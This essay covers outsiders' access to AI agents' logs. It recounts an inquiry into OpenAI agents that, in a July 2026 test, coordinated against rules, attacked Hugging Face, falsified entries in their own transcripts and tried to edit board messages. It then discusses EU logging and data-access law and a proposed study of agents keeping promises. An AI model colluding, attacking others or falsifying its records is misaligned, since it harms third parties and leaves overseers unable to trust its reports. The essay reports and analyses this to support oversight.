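An earlier inquiry at OpenAI is the most detailed precedent for reading agents' logs on a company's premises. During a test in July 2026, agents working for OpenAI coordinated against the rules, although the company had meant to keep them apart. They also attacked the AI company Hugging Face and falsified some of their own records. Because all the agents worked for OpenAI, their messages were not multi-principal interactions. The inquiry is still relevant because of how three outsiders came to read those messages and the terms on which they could publish.

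The Decoder reported that after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR and OpenAI agreed on an inquiry on July 29. The results appeared on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

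#### How the data grew

OpenAI first invited the three for two days. After they drafted a report and noted what their data lacked, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. Over the six days they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request further datasets, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the models' raw reasoning. The investigators also received over 70,000 messages and files from the board.

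Changing the selection rule was at least as valuable as enlarging the sample. A sample of agents chosen for signs of an attack can show how they attacked, but not what share of agents took part. With nearly all the agents that had used the board, the investigators could estimate that about 700 of roughly 1,200 took part in the attack. Similarly, a researcher who asks a marketplace for "negotiations that went wrong" couldn't tell what share of negotiations did, and would do better to ask for every negotiation in a given month.

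The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, which the investigators needed to work out who had influenced whom. They reconstructed approximate times and tested their method on 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI retrieved. Other holders of records could, with little effort, provide a small sample of exact data like this so that outsiders can measure the error in a large, incomplete dataset.

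#### Falsified entries

An automated search found falsified entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The ones it found were small tests. Wijk and colleagues know that the search missed some cases and cannot rule out more elaborate ones, which would have been harder to detect. They also found agents trying to edit or delete messages on the board but saw none succeed.

Researchers should not apply the 7% figure to commercial logs, because these agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and so had a reason to alter them. The finding does show that an agent's log is not always an independent record of what the agent did. To find out whether a seller's agent kept a promise, researchers should check records the agent cannot write to, such as the buyer's or the delivery company's.

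#### Who read the transcripts, and who paid

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. They describe the agents' judgement as much worse than that of human researchers, and they found the agents' work hard to check. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. The main model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered some of the agents involved in the incident. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

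A university without free credits from a company would face the same cost to study a year of agents' negotiations. Most questions about bargaining need only a few fields from each log, so the holder of the logs could extract those fields and give them to researchers, along with a random sample of full transcripts for checking the extraction.

#### The terms of publication

The investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers where it had done so, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. The private version had over 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

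These terms were looser than those METR (2026) worked under two months earlier, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. That evaluation was done under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. A right to approve the whole text gives a company more power than a right to remove secrets, because the company can also object to conclusions that reveal no secrets.

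OpenAI published its own account on the same day. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside one is 91, according to Fortune (2026). Readers can compare the two, but the outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not verify its claims.

#### What critics said about the terms

In online discussion of the report, critics objected that the team was too small and its task too narrow. OpenAI had set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, although related misconduct had started earlier and continued afterwards. The seven agreed questions did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, so they could not test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. Some critics did not consider the inquiry independent, because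 OpenAI could edit the report and would decide whether to invite the same people again.

Wijk and colleagues confirm most of the facts behind these objections. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions, describe OpenAI as very forthcoming, and think the inquiry sets a strong precedent.

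The critics have the better argument about control. An inquiry cannot establish how often something happens if the company under investigation chooses the dates, and investigators who depend on that company for future access have a reason to be lenient. Still, one of the sharpest critics praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms, and the report is useful evidence. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and widened the dataset after the investigators pointed out its limits. Readers also know that the scope was narrow because the investigators had secured the right to describe it.

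The inquiry leaves a harder problem unsolved for studies of commerce, where the agents in a negotiation may belong to different providers. OpenAI held every transcript because every agent was its own. If the bakery's provider had admitted three researchers for six days, they would have read only the bakery's half of many negotiations.

### Laws on keeping logs and laws on sharing them

Some critics wanted investigators with legal powers, like those who examine air accidents. Researchers need laws that make companies keep logs and laws that make companies show them to somebody, since a right to see records is of little use once the holder has deleted them. In July 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI accused it of deleting ChatGPT conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

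The EU's AI Act belongs to the first kind. Its logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Such systems must be able to record events automatically, and the six-month minimum applies to their logs.

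An agent that picks job candidates for an employer or decides on loans could count as high-risk under the Act. An agent is not high-risk merely because it spends money, for example on a dough mixer, nor is a marketplace merely because it hosts agents. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires records that help to trace risks and monitor the system, which need not include a transcript of every negotiation.

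The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of August 2, 2026 for most of these uses. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the duty does not yet bind anyone. The new dates are worth checking against the text in force, since the timetable has already changed once.

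Under the EU AI Act, authorities can demand the logs of high-risk systems from providers, but academics have no such right. The Act's separate rules for makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, cover documentation, testing and risk, and do not give researchers access to customers' logs either.

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some companies share data with researchers. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a designation that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the platform a request. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and make their results available free of charge. Detailed rules for non-public data took effect on October 29, 2025. Harrington and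 Vermeulen explain that a platform can resist only if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information.

On paper, these terms are better for researchers than any that a company has offered voluntarily, because the platform chooses neither the applicants nor the topic. However, the regulator may approve only research on "systemic risks" in the EU or on what platforms do about them. A study of whether agents keep promises would therefore have to present broken promises as, for example, a large-scale threat to consumer protection.

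The law has no category for agent marketplaces. A new marketplace would be covered only if it counted as an online platform, reached 45 million users and was designated. Moltbook's 2.6 million registered agents would be far too few, even if every one counted as a user in the EU. When two companies' agents deal with each other directly through A2A, there is no platform to which anyone could send a request.

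The law could cover agents that trade on a site already on the list, such as Amazon's store. Researchers could then ask for orders, complaints and perhaps messages. Amazon would not normally know which model a customer's agent ran on, so the records would still lack the information needed to link a deal to a model's test score.

Researchers might also be able to get data from AI applications. Nicholas noted in 2024 that a chatbot with enough users might count as a very large search engine, though regulators might treat its conversations as private and therefore exempt. Two European research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had already asked Microsoft for data that included public use of its Copilot assistant. If regulators accepted such requests for a service that also runs customers' agents, researchers might get the buyer's half of a negotiation from the AI company and the agreed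 terms from the marketplace. They would have to make two separate requests and find a way to match the records.

### A request for five fields

Suppose researchers want to know whether models that score higher on cooperation tests more often keep the agreements they make. They could ask for everything in the logs, but every extra field gives the holders another reason to refuse. Each row of their data would describe one promise, and would need only:

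1. a random code for the deal, the same in every company's records
2. a code for the owner of each agent
3. the exact version of the model behind the agent that promised
4. the kind of promise, and whether the agent could carry it out by itself
5. whether it kept the promise, according to someone other than the promising side

The mixer deal would give two rows. In one, the bakery's agent promises to pay, and the payment service confirms that it did. In the other, the dealer's agent promises delivery by the 18th, and the delivery company's records show that the mixer arrived on the 21st. The rows contain no price, message, name or price limit. Researchers don't need the price limits here because they are not measuring how the two sides divided the gain.

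The owner codes let researchers exclude deals within one company and identify when the same principal made several deals. The fourth field separates the agent's conduct from its principal's. A late van is weak evidence about the model, but an agent that agrees to send a data file and never does is closer to a player who defects in a laboratory game. Researchers would base the main result on promises that agents could carry out alone, and report the others separately.

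The table shows how far each route could supply the five fields for both sides.

| Route | What it could supply | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Promises and outcomes, where jobs go through public escrow | Model versions |
| Release on request | Promises and perhaps outcomes, from a marketplace | Model versions, unless owners declare them |
| Donation by users | All five fields, if both sides donate | Every deal in which one side refuses |
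| Research interface | Whatever the marketplace stores | Model versions, unless application makers offer an interface too |
| Queries run by holders | All five, if the holders share a deal code | Detail that might explain a surprising result |
| On-premises access | One company's records in full | The other side, unless one company serves both |
| Compulsion by law | The marketplace's part, if the law covers it | Most agent marketplaces, and anything already deleted |

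Queries run by the holders look like the most promising single route for ordinary commerce, provided that several holders cooperate. It could work as follows:

1. The researchers name a period that ended long enough ago for the promises to have fallen due, and ask for every agreement between declared agents in it.
2. The marketplace gives each agreement a random code and sends the code, with the order number, to both sides' application makers and to the payment and delivery companies.
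3. The application makers return the code with the model version. The other companies return it with the outcome.
4. An independent host, such as a university's secure data centre, joins the answers and never receives the order numbers.
5. The researchers test their code on invented data, and the host runs it on the real table.
6. The host releases the number of promises made and kept for each model, with error estimates that allow for repeated deals by one owner.

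No company would see the whole table. The marketplace could not choose only flattering cases, because the rule in the first step covers every case. A second team could ask the host to run different code. The companies would still need a legal basis for using any personal data, and permission under their contracts. The researchers should also see a sample of real rows on the host's premises, to catch errors that the invented data did not contain.

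Researchers have to measure outcomes using records that exist for every deal. Suppose one model keeps 90% of its promises and another keeps 95%, and each has made 1,000. If researchers relied on buyers' reports instead, and buyers reported 80% of broken promises but only 20% of kept ones, the reports would cover 180 kept and 80 broken promises for the first model, and 190 kept and 40 broken for the second. The models would appear to keep 69% and 83% of their promises, so a real gap of 5 percentage points would look like more than 13.

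The study need not be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 95% at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the researchers need about this many promises from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 431

The first bracket comes from the threshold and the 80% chance, the second measures how much the outcomes vary, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Like the calculation for wrong labels, this one assumes that the promises are independent. The study would still need several models with different scores. A few thousand promises might be enough for a first study.

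The researchers should run the cooperation tests during the same months and on the same model versions. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers were not transparent enough about model versions or the filters added around a model, which makes research hard to reproduce. If a provider retires a version before anyone has tested it, researchers can no longer use the deals it made in the comparison.

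A smaller version could start without any company's permission by combining open release with donation. The Agent Commerce Protocol's public escrow records already show how each job ended. Researchers could recruit owners of contractor agents and ask which model versions they had used, and when. They could partly check the answers against providers' bills that list usage by model. They would have to drop jobs in which the client, contractor and evaluator seem to belong to one owner. Owners whose agents often fail might also not volunteer.
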